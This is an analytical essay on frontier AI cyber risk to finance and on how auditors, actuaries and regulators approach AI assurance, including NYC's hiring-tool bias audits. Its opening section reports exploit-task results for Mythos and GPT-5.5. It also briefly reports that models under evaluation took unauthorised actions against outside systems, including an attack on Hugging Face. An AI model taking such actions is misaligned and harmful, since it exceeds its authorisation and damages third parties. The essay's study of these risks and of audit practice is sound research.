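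On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, had since co-founded Anthropic. Aldasoro and colleagues describe tests of Mythos by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 95 narrow tasks, the model had to exploit a deliberately planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, passed 71.4%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, each model took over the whole network in some of its attempts.

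Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that each attempt at a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones. If a $75 attempt works once in 1,000 tries and a $7,500 attempt works three times in ten, each success costs $75,000 with the cheap model and $25,000 with the expensive one. The better model would then be cheaper for attackers, which is a reason for developers to control who can use it.

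Defenders also used these models. The number of security flaws fixed each month in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. But Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system and an attacker needs only one way in. If a bank has 1,000 systems and each independently has a 0.1% chance of an open flaw, the chance that at least one is open is 63%. Halving that chance for every system lowers the overall figure only to 39%.

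Financial authorities reacted quickly. In May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had warned that frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (City AM, *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*). The European Central Bank told banks to fix their technology faster, while American regulators set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

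In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, including insurers, followed with *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It concluded that these models can discover large numbers of flaws, many of them serious, and that criminals could build them into an attack that runs without human intervention. The ESRB wanted its advice to apply to all current frontier models, not only Mythos.

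At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20 countries in his other role as chair of the Financial Stability Board. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that he called AI-driven cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and asked firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once. By then the evidence was no longer limited to simulations. AI models under evaluation at several organisations had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems, including the attack on Hugging Face the previous month.

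These authorities were describing malicious use in which financial firms were the victims. A bank can easily record this in its risk register, because the bank bears the loss. The register would still not include harm that a stranger might do to someone else with the bank's own chatbot.

The externality also shows up in what banks pay for defence, since even a bank that bought no AI would have to protect itself against AI threats. *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in December JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared paying AI companies for this protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an arsonist intends the fire, while AI companies mostly sell to people who don't want to attack banks.

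### Had the security teams covered it already?

Anyone who worked in a bank or insurer in these years could object that AI guidance was the wrong place to look for advice on malicious actors, because these firms already had dedicated security teams to keep intruders out and fraud teams to catch false claims. In a late 2022 survey of 562 internal audit leaders, published in the IIA's 2023 brief, 78% rated cybersecurity a high or very high risk, more than any other subject. An auditor could reasonably leave criminals out of an AI checklist if another checklist covered them.

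Money laundering is the strongest evidence for this view. A criminal who moves stolen money through a bank harms people outside it, while the bank loses nothing and may even earn fees. Yet banks identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones, because the law requires it and the fines are large. Banks also use AI to do this. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate by HSBC that its AI tool finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old system, with 60% fewer alerts. The professions could deal with harm to third parties when the law made it expensive to ignore.

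The objection is right about attacks on the firm and crime through its accounts, but weaker on the speed of change. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, about seven critical flaws, the most severe category in public databases, came to light each day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that the software industry's growth explains part of the rise. Suppose one in 20 of these flaws affects a particular bank, and its engineers can install 250 fixes a year. At ten flaws a day, the bank needs about 180 fixes a year and keeps up. At 20 a day, it needs 365 and ends the year 115 behind, even though its procedures are unchanged and have all worked.

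It also leaves a gap between the teams. The fraudster on the insurer's website is not an intruder, so the security team has no reason to object. The scam involves no claim or payment at the insurer, so the fraud team never sees it. The people responsible for AI test whether the chatbot answers questions about policies, and it does. NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) brings some of this work together by covering both the security risks of AI systems and the use of AI for defence.

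The insurer could borrow from the anti-money-laundering team and treat chatbot visitors somewhat as a bank treats account holders. It could limit the chatbot to insurance, cap the number of messages per visitor, and have somebody read a sample of conversations for signs of fraud. One visitor who asks for 5,000 letters would stand out, but 500 visitors who ask for ten each might not, so these measures would stop careless fraudsters more often than careful ones.

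Banks do this work on payments because the law requires it, but few laws yet require it of companies that offer chatbots. The EU's 2026 ban on nudification apps comes close to doing so, because providers can breach the ban by not having adequate safeguards.

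## Why the professions saw AI this way

By 2023 the professional bodies could have read about general-purpose models and criminals who might use them, but most still treated AI as a new case of a problem their members already handled. One possible reason is that they wanted the work. Another is that auditing favours whatever an auditor can check from records. Or the bodies may have given sensible advice about the systems that organisations were then running. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what the bodies would write.

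### Competition for work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed the competitive explanation in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, arguing that professions compete for jurisdiction, the right to deal with particular problems. A contest can start when social or technical change weakens a profession's hold on its work or opens up a new area, as computers did. A later review, also called *The system of professions*, quotes Abbott's view that only professions use abstract knowledge "to annex new areas". Other occupations can also have licences, as beauticians do, or codes of ethics, as estate agents do. Abbott's example of annexation, quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), is medicine, which had recently taken on alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Treating a child's restlessness becomes medical work once doctors classify it as a condition.

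Professions can redefine a fault in an AI system as a problem they know how to solve. If a hiring tool rejects too many women, an auditor can call it a missing control and recommend a monthly review. An actuary can call it a proxy effect and recommend a different formula. A lawyer can call it discrimination and recommend switching the tool off, and all three may be right.

*Annexing New Audit Spaces* (Andon, Free and O'Dwyer, 2015) reviews what happened when accountants tried to audit things other than company accounts. They had a commercial reason for this. For every £1 that Britain's 100 largest listed companies paid in audit fees, they paid their auditors 20p for other services in 1992 and £3.70 by 2001. In 1996 a committee of the American accountants' institute proposed six new services, including checks on information systems, electronic commerce and care of the elderly.

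When accountants expanded beyond financial statements, they succeeded in auditing whether public bodies spend money efficiently but failed with WebTrust, a seal of approval for websites. In 2005 Shell stopped using two large accountancy firms to check its sustainability report and appointed a panel of experts on social issues instead. Accountants usually promoted their independence, which buyers did not always value. Andon and colleagues cite a survey of finance officers at 350 Dutch companies, who cared most about expertise and objectivity when they bought checks on anything other than financial statements. If buyers of AI assurance have the same priorities, accountants will need to show that they understand AI.

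Abbott's theory is better at identifying where professions will compete than who will win, according to the review of his book. It is therefore more useful for explaining what the professional bodies claimed about AI than for predicting which profession would do the work.

### Making AI checkable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). To meet those demands, organisations had to put their performance into a form that an auditor could check. Power argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver, and that auditors imposed their own values on the organisations they examined, often with harmful side effects.

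As Mökander explains Power's argument, auditing is a "ritual" in that its main product is comfort, although auditors do examine possible fraud. Mökander views this fairly favourably, because a regular and open procedure can help people with competing interests trust one another.

Auditors may report what they can check instead of what people need to know. Suppose a company has 400 employees who use a chatbot to answer customers. The auditor can establish that 392 of them, or 98%, have taken a training course. Nobody has recorded how many customers received wrong answers, so the auditor reports the training rate but no error rate. The next year, managers work on getting the last eight employees through the course.

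*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three of the weaknesses in Power's original argument. The argument relied heavily on British examples, tended to "sample on the dependent variable" by studying places where auditing had taken hold and neglecting those where it had not, and lacked a mechanism to explain how the effects persist. Power later proposed the audit trail as that mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021). Producing a trail gives the auditor something to check and also shapes how people in the organisation are inclined to act.

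### Proportionate advice

The simplest explanation is that the professional bodies advised organisations that ran narrow models, for which testing against an intended purpose works well. On this view, ISACA was dividing the work sensibly when it told IT auditors to leave algorithms to specialists.

The three explanations predict different things.

| | Competition for work | Making AI checkable | Proportionate advice |
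|---|---|---|---|
| What a body writes about its members | They are the right people to lead | No particular prediction | They should do part of the job and call in specialists |
| The evidence it recommends | Whatever members already know how to collect | Records, sometimes in place of a test | Whatever suits the systems in use |
| What changes after ChatGPT's release | Larger claims, extended to the new tools | New kinds of record | New methods, fairly soon |

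### Who should lead

Several professions claimed to be best placed to lead on AI. Buckley, in *Accountants best placed to lead ethical AI use*, reports that the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand wanted accountants to lead the ethical adoption of AI. Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance*, made the same claim for actuaries on the IFoA's blog, under the heading "Risk is our language". The privacy officers' association had explored whether its members could take responsibility for AI, and IFoA staff had noted in 2023 that actuaries did not want to be left behind.

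Accountants and actuaries cannot both be the best placed, and their arguments are similar, since both cite professional ethics. Bhattacharyya adds accountability, sound judgement and long experience of risk, but a pharmacist or a civil engineer could say much the same. This fits Abbott's account, in which a profession extends its territory by describing its skills in general terms. Bhattacharyya also argues, more specifically, that actuaries design and test predictive models, which few accountants could say of themselves.

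Money was a motive for the large accountancy firms. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance on AI, and that accountancy firms hoped to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social reports. This motive was weaker for the IIA, because most internal auditors are paid by the organisation they examine and do not compete for clients.

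The competitive explanation fits banking supervisors least well. American banks have some choice of supervisor, but supervisors do not bid against accountants or lawyers for work. Prenio and Yong found that supervisors still fitted AI into their existing standards. In 2026 the American agencies left generative AI out of their model risk guidance, which would be an odd choice if they were trying to expand their authority. Competition may, however, have encouraged other professions to use familiar categories.

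### What auditors told interviewers

Official documents rarely mention fear or rivalry, so interviews are useful. *Collective professional role identity in the age of artificial intelligence* (Goto, 2021) studied auditors in Japan, where the press had widely covered researchers' warnings that AI could replace accountants. Goto analysed texts from the Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants and held 42 interviews in 2017 and 2018, mostly with people leading AI projects at the four largest firms.

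The auditors had a reassuring view of their future, in which AI would take over the tedious work and leave them more time for judgement and for advising clients. One partner said AI would never replace auditors, although another thought their number could fall by half. The auditors also saw a new market in checking the quality of clients' data and AI.

The institute admitted that accountants might be unable to judge whether an AI system's logic was sound. It proposed that they bring in statisticians and AI experts, supervise them, and keep responsibility for the audit opinion. This complicates the explanation that the profession's view of AI was proportionate. A profession that leaves algorithms to specialists may be honest about its limits, but it may also be keeping control of the conclusion while other people supply the knowledge.

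In *Old game, new rules and 'odd friends'*, Köktener and Tunçalp (2021) studied one of the Big Four firms through 25 interviews and direct observation. They used Abbott's division of professional work into diagnosis, treatment and inference, which is the reasoning that connects the other two. They found that digital tools mainly affected diagnosis and treatment, where auditors could reduce conflict by working with other experts. In inference, auditors' capacity for abstract reasoning helped them keep their position.

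In *Accepting the future as ever-changing*, Goto (2022) interviewed 16 members of one Japanese firm's AI taskforce between 2017 and January 2020, some of them several times. Press articles about the end of auditing worried all of them. They named start-ups, large IT companies and even the tax office as possible competitors, and they closely watched the other three big firms. This is the best direct evidence that competition shaped how auditors saw AI, because the auditors described the threat themselves.

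The same interviews also support the other two explanations. A partner told Goto that "the process is more important than conclusions in auditing", and could hardly imagine using AI for judgements unless its reasoning was clear enough to record. That attitude fits Power's argument. The taskforce found that the available tools were often poor, especially at reading contracts in Japanese, so some of its caution was proportionate.

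Goto's own interpretation gives less weight to calculation than any of these, and if it is right, some of what looks like strategy may be habit. Nearly all the interviewees had passed the same examination, trained in the same way and had no particular experience of AI. Goto argues that their place in the profession directed their attention to whatever would support it, and away from radically different approaches.

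These studies have limits. The taskforce members volunteered because they were interested in AI, and the Japanese interviews ended almost three years before ChatGPT's release. The interviewees talked mainly about using AI to audit accounts, and only occasionally about auditing a client's AI. The studies cover only auditors, so they give no direct evidence about the motives of actuaries, supervisors or compliance officers.

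### Records in place of tests

Nearly every guide to AI calls for records, but this is weak evidence for Power's explanation, because good testing needs records too. Cases in which a record is used in place of a test are better evidence.

People can complete some checks on AI without finding out what the system does. These include the IIA's interviews about black-box systems and the list of courses that a company can offer as proof under the EU's softened rule on AI literacy.

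Auditors had an alternative in what Mökander describes as a separate tradition of auditing, in which social scientists have run field experiments since the 1950s. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that were similar except for the names. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. The researchers did not need the employers' logs, policies or permission. They wanted to expose unfairness rather than provide the comfort that Power says auditors produce.

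An internal auditor could have adapted the method for a hiring tool by submitting 1,000 CVs twice under different names and comparing the scores. This would have missed bias in a tool that ignored names and inferred ethnicity from postcodes, but it would have tested the tool's behaviour directly. The IIA's bias procedure instead started from the organisation's own intended results. Auditors relied heavily on documents and interviews when they did not have to, which is good evidence for Power's argument.

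The wish for something easy to check explains the views of bankers and actuaries much less well. A validator who compares forecast defaults with real ones is testing a model against outcomes as well as checking its paperwork. The actuaries who worked out how to remove proxy discrimination from prices started with a harm and then looked for a way to measure it, even though the necessary data were often missing.

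### Whether the advice changed after 2022

The idea that the professions gave AI attention in proportion to its use in their work best fits the years before ChatGPT. Goto reviewed 1,663 articles published in the Japanese institute's journal between 2009 and 2018 and found no mention of AI before January 2016. Of the 627 articles from 2016 to 2018, 23 (less than 4%) mentioned it. The institute's members had few working examples of AI in audits at the time, so that level of coverage seems about right.

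If the professional bodies were matching their advice to the technology, they should have changed it once office workers began using chatbots. Some did, including the IIA, whose 2024 framework had auditors look for unapproved uses of AI. COSO assumed until 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, that AI would give repeatable results.

Other advice changed little. In August 2023 the IIA still considered its 2017 framework largely relevant. Two years later Bhattacharyya acknowledged that AI brings new uncertainty but wrote that the discipline of managing risk "remains comfortably familiar". In June 2026 the UK's main accountancy bodies set out to remind accountants of their ethical duties when they develop, deploy or use AI, in CCAB's draft *Statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). That is reasonable, since a duty to be competent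 and honest does not depend on the tool, but accountants who already accept the duty still have to find out how to test a chatbot.

Slow procedures could also explain the delay. Committees rarely revise these texts, so an old framing of AI could remain in them even if every member knew it no longer fitted.

### How much selected documents can settle

No published study appears to have systematically coded what all four professions wrote about AI. Goto's work on the Japanese institute comes closest, but it covers only one body and stops in 2018. Bruno and Skoglund's master's thesis, *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four* (2024), found that the four largest accountancy firms emphasised a human-centred approach and staff training in their reports, and called for adaptable regulation. Because these firms have services to sell, their reports are better evidence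 of marketing than of professional standards.

Any comparison of the explanations rests on selected documents, mostly in English and mostly about AI. Critics found the same weakness in Power's book. Someone who read only the 23 Japanese articles that mention AI would think the institute was preoccupied with it, but AI was a minor topic across all 627 articles. Selected documents are stronger evidence of what a body wrote than of what it ignored, because advice missing from its AI guide may be in another document.

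With that caution, proportion seems the best explanation for what the professions wrote before 2022, and it is the only one of the three that readily accounts for the banking supervisors. It explains later years less well, because some bodies kept their old advice even though their members were using a different kind of system. Power's argument best explains why auditors and compliance officers so often accepted a document as proof. Competition explains the claims to lead, and the Japanese interviews show that the fear behind such claims was real, but it does less to explain why a profession chose one method of checking AI over another.

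A fuller study could distinguish between the explanations by coding and dating everything each body published. If a profession claimed to lead more often soon after a rival published guidance, that would support the competition explanation. If new methods followed the spread of new tools among members, that would support proportion. Power's explanation would gain support if bodies kept recommending record-keeping even where a direct test was cheap and easy to run.

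## What audits of deployed AI systems took from these ideas

Organisations that use AI can now pay an outsider to audit it. Sellers of these audits borrowed most of their methods from accountants, internal auditors and bankers, and turned them into services with fixed steps and a result that customers can show to others. The audits differ mainly in whether the auditor examines the AI system or the organisation's procedures for managing it.

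To get such a check, the recruiting firm whose software rejected 3,000 trainee applicants could ask a certifier to examine its procedures, ask an auditor to measure one property of the software, or ask for a judgement on both against a list of criteria.

### Certifying the procedures

In December 2023 two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an "AI management system". This is not software but the set of policies, responsibilities, assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. To gain a certificate, the recruiting firm would go through roughly these steps:

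1. Managers decide which systems and departments to cover, adopt an AI policy and name the people responsible.
2. The firm assesses its risks, chooses controls, and gives reasons for leaving out any of the controls the standard lists.
3. It assesses how the software could affect individuals, groups and society.
4. It runs the controls, measures whether they work, carries out internal audits and reports the results to senior managers.
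5. Auditors from a certification body read the documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

Controls, internal audit and management review all come from the auditing tradition. Assessing effects on people goes further than the IIA's 2017 framework or the American guidance on model risk, both of which treated harm mainly as a loss to the organisation.

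The certificate covers the firm's procedures. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a firm whose monthly samples suggest that 12% of its rejections are wrong can keep its certificate if it records the figure, compares it with its own threshold and follows its own rules for responding. A certifier should object if the firm has never taken a sample. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation, so a job applicant who sees one on the firm's website would need to check that it covers recruitment.

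A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements, including some on auditors' competence, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Kim and colleagues class ISO/IEC 42001 with the bankers' 2011 guidance and NIST's framework, as tools that organisations mainly use internally. Certification brings in an outsider, but the outsider still judges the firm's internal arrangements.

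### Measuring one property

New York City took the opposite approach in *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law combines independent review from accounting, measurement of outputs from banking, and notice from compliance.

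The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the firm, and the software selects 400 men and 300 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and ethnicity. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

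American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The city's law requires the firm to publish its ratio of 0.75. It does not require the firm to reach 0.8 or any other figure, find out why women did worse, or change the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a federal investigator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published ratio.

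The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and the software had selected eight men and six women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap of two people could easily be luck. With 1,000 in each group, the gap is nearly five standard errors, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

The median rule can hide a large gap. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the firm interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 140 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.43.

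The ratio also does not measure whether the software chooses suitable people. A tool that picked applicants at random would give every large group a ratio close to 1. Because the audit covers only sex and ethnicity, a tool that rejected everybody over 50 could also have ratios close to 1.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the published audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers had mostly hired Cornell University graduates or offered well-known internships. Eighteen (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice for applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

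These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers an employer only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to publish, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

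Nearly all the impact ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some people in the industry thought that many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8.

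Selective publication can make audit results look better overall than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If all the other employers publish their audits but only one in ten of those below 0.8 does, the public sees 55 audits, of which only 5 (9%) have a ratio below 0.8.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

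This finding can be consistent with the earlier study because one audit contains many ratios. A full set has 23, covering two sexes, seven ethnic categories and their 14 combinations. If 3% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of such audits would contain at least one. The share of low ratios and the share of audits with a low ratio are both accurate descriptions, and a company could report whichever suited it.

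Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or ethnicity, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the software selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 200 applicants did not state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such a ratio could move by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group:

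- If all 200 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 360 / 1,200 = 30%, and the ratio 0.75.
- If all 200 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 560 / 1,200 = 47%, and the ratio 1.17.

In audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and ethnicity, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a clean result doubtful.

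Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The city lets auditors use invented "test data" if there are too few real records, and about 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which almost guarantees that groups will appear to be treated equally. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a firm could post an audit containing little or none of its own data. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

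Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York firms avoided AI hiring tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because these firms presumably went back to recruiters, who have their own biases and aren't audited under the law. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination.

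### Auditing the enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

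The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had received very few complaints, but the test showed that this could not be taken as a sign that employers were complying.

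The Comptroller's staff also repeated one of the department's checks, a review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the staff found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The companies were identified through what they had published, so the review does not cover employers that published nothing.

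The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that does these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

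### Auditing against fixed criteria

The city's rules define the ratio but leave much else undecided. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor has to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Accountants handle this discretion by agreeing on criteria in advance, and AI auditors have tried to do the same.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, proposed the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of conditions derived from a law or standard. It follows the pattern of an attestation engagement, with the company doing the tests and the auditor checking them:

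1. The auditor learns what the system does, through a questionnaire or interviews, and decides what the audit covers.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that says whether the system met each criterion, with an overall opinion and the level of assurance.
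5. The system receives a certificate that states the outcome.

Lam and colleagues drew up 14 criteria for audits under New York's law. Eight concern the calculation of the impact ratio. Among other things, the company must justify what it counts as a good outcome and test whether differences between groups are statistically significant. The choice of outcome can change the ratio. If the recruiting firm interviews 40% of men and 38% of women but hires 10% of men and 7% of women, the ratio is 0.95 for interviews and 0.7 for hires.

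The other six criteria go beyond the law's minimum and cover governance and risk assessment. The company must name somebody who is accountable for bias, show that this person has carried out their duties, and show that it has identified the relevant risks. Lam and colleagues give an example of how the risk assessment can affect the statistics. If it shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the ratio accounts for a candidate's position in the list.

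Under this design, auditors examine both the system and the procedures, but they learn about the system mostly from tests that the company ran. Lam and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. But an auditor may never notice that a test is missing if the company did not think to run it. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

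When criteria are fixed, the argument also shifts to who writes them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer answered that its scores met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same thing for each group.

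An auditor could correctly pass or fail the same tool on the same data, depending on the criterion. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 60% of those it flags reoffend and 20% of those it does not flag do. A flag then means the same thing in both groups. But if half of the first group reoffends and 30% of the second, the tool must flag 750 people in the first and 250 in the second. It then flags 300 of the 500 people in the first group who never reoffend (60%), and 100 of the 700 in the second (14%).

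Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that has sold audits under New York's law since 2022, and they openly discuss the commercial pressures it faces. Little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win customers. Companies can also shop around for a favourable opinion. If five auditors each have an independent 30% chance of passing a doubtful tool, a company that tries all five has an 83% chance of finding one that will. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit from that firm with a failure of any kind.

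### Lessons from other audited industries

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, studied audits in other fields, including finance, food, nursing homes and vehicle emissions. They found that the word "audit" covers very different arrangements, and they collected evidence on which features matter. The table compares some of this evidence with New York's law.

| Feature | Evidence from other fields | New York's hiring law |
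|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit | Complaints can predict real problems, but some communities complain less | Employers decide whether the law covers them |
| Independence | Environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them | The auditor can have no other stake in the tool or employer, but the employer picks and pays |
| Access | Every scheme surveyed gave auditors some confidential information | The supplier often holds the model and data |
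| Training and standards | Training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent | A formula for the ratio, but no accreditation |
| After the audit | Publishing results improved behaviour in some fields and not in others | A summary on the employer's website, and no duty to fix anything |

The evidence on payment is especially strong because it comes from a two-year randomised trial. Studies of car inspections also found that owners who could choose their own inspector favoured lenient ones. An analysis of almost 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues suggested that a regulator or accrediting body could choose AI auditors, or that a central fund could pay them.

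Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, which supports the case for training and clear standards. But very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking, and several studies found that stricter licensing of accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality. Changing auditors regularly may bring a fresh look but lose knowledge about the client. Evidence from restaurants and factories may not carry over to AI, and Raji and colleagues treat their survey as a first step.

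They make a stronger case that an audit may differ little from one the company does itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and need not act on the result. They cite a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software. The auditor reviewed the documents for just one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models, and HireVue made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report.

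### When the government is the one using AI

A public auditor does not have to win the customer's business, which removes one of these problems. The same State Comptroller has examined New York governments' own use of AI. In 2023 an audit found that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", as City & State (2023) reported. City agencies were using AI tools without standard rules for responsible use.

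A follow-up in 2026 found that the city had carried out only some of the recommendations. City & State (2026) reported that the city was relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office pointed out that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, greater use of AI, or both.

The state government did no better. Its agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, catch fraudulent driving licence applications and assist older people, according to Government Technology. The Comptroller found that the state had no inventory of its AI, too little training for staff, and an eight-page policy that referred agencies to federal documents for details.

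Like the IIA's governance procedures, these audits look for owners, policies, training and inventories. An auditor can find that the state has no inventory without learning whether the software that listens to prisoners' calls is accurate. The Comptroller's helpline test in the hiring audit is a better model, because staff tried the service and counted the failures.

### An early test of third-party assurance

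Kim and colleagues designed their 2026 prototype to examine procedures and results together. An assurer interviews six kinds of people, from senior managers to those whom the system affects, and covers seven stages, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. The assurer also collects data, code and documents. A grid describes four levels of maturity for each topic, with separate grades for how the team worked and what it produced. The final report gives one of four overall results, the lowest being that the assurer did not have enough access to judge.

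The researchers tried it on two systems. The first tagged business documents for a large private company, which had already abandoned the system, and the second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, then asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted its users, and one person involved described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, an employee who used the system wanted to know how it affected applicants but had no way to find out. Kim and colleagues concluded that assurance may be most valuable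 early, before a company has spent much money.

These trials are limited evidence that the method works. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so they tested the half of the method that examines procedures but not the half that examines results. They also looked back at work already done and did not follow either organisation to see whether it improved. PwC, an accountancy firm preparing to sell assurance on AI, paid for part of the research. Kim and colleagues state these limits and say that proof would need a long randomised study. They still have more evidence than much of the field, since a review they cite found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had not even suggestive evidence of being usable or effective.

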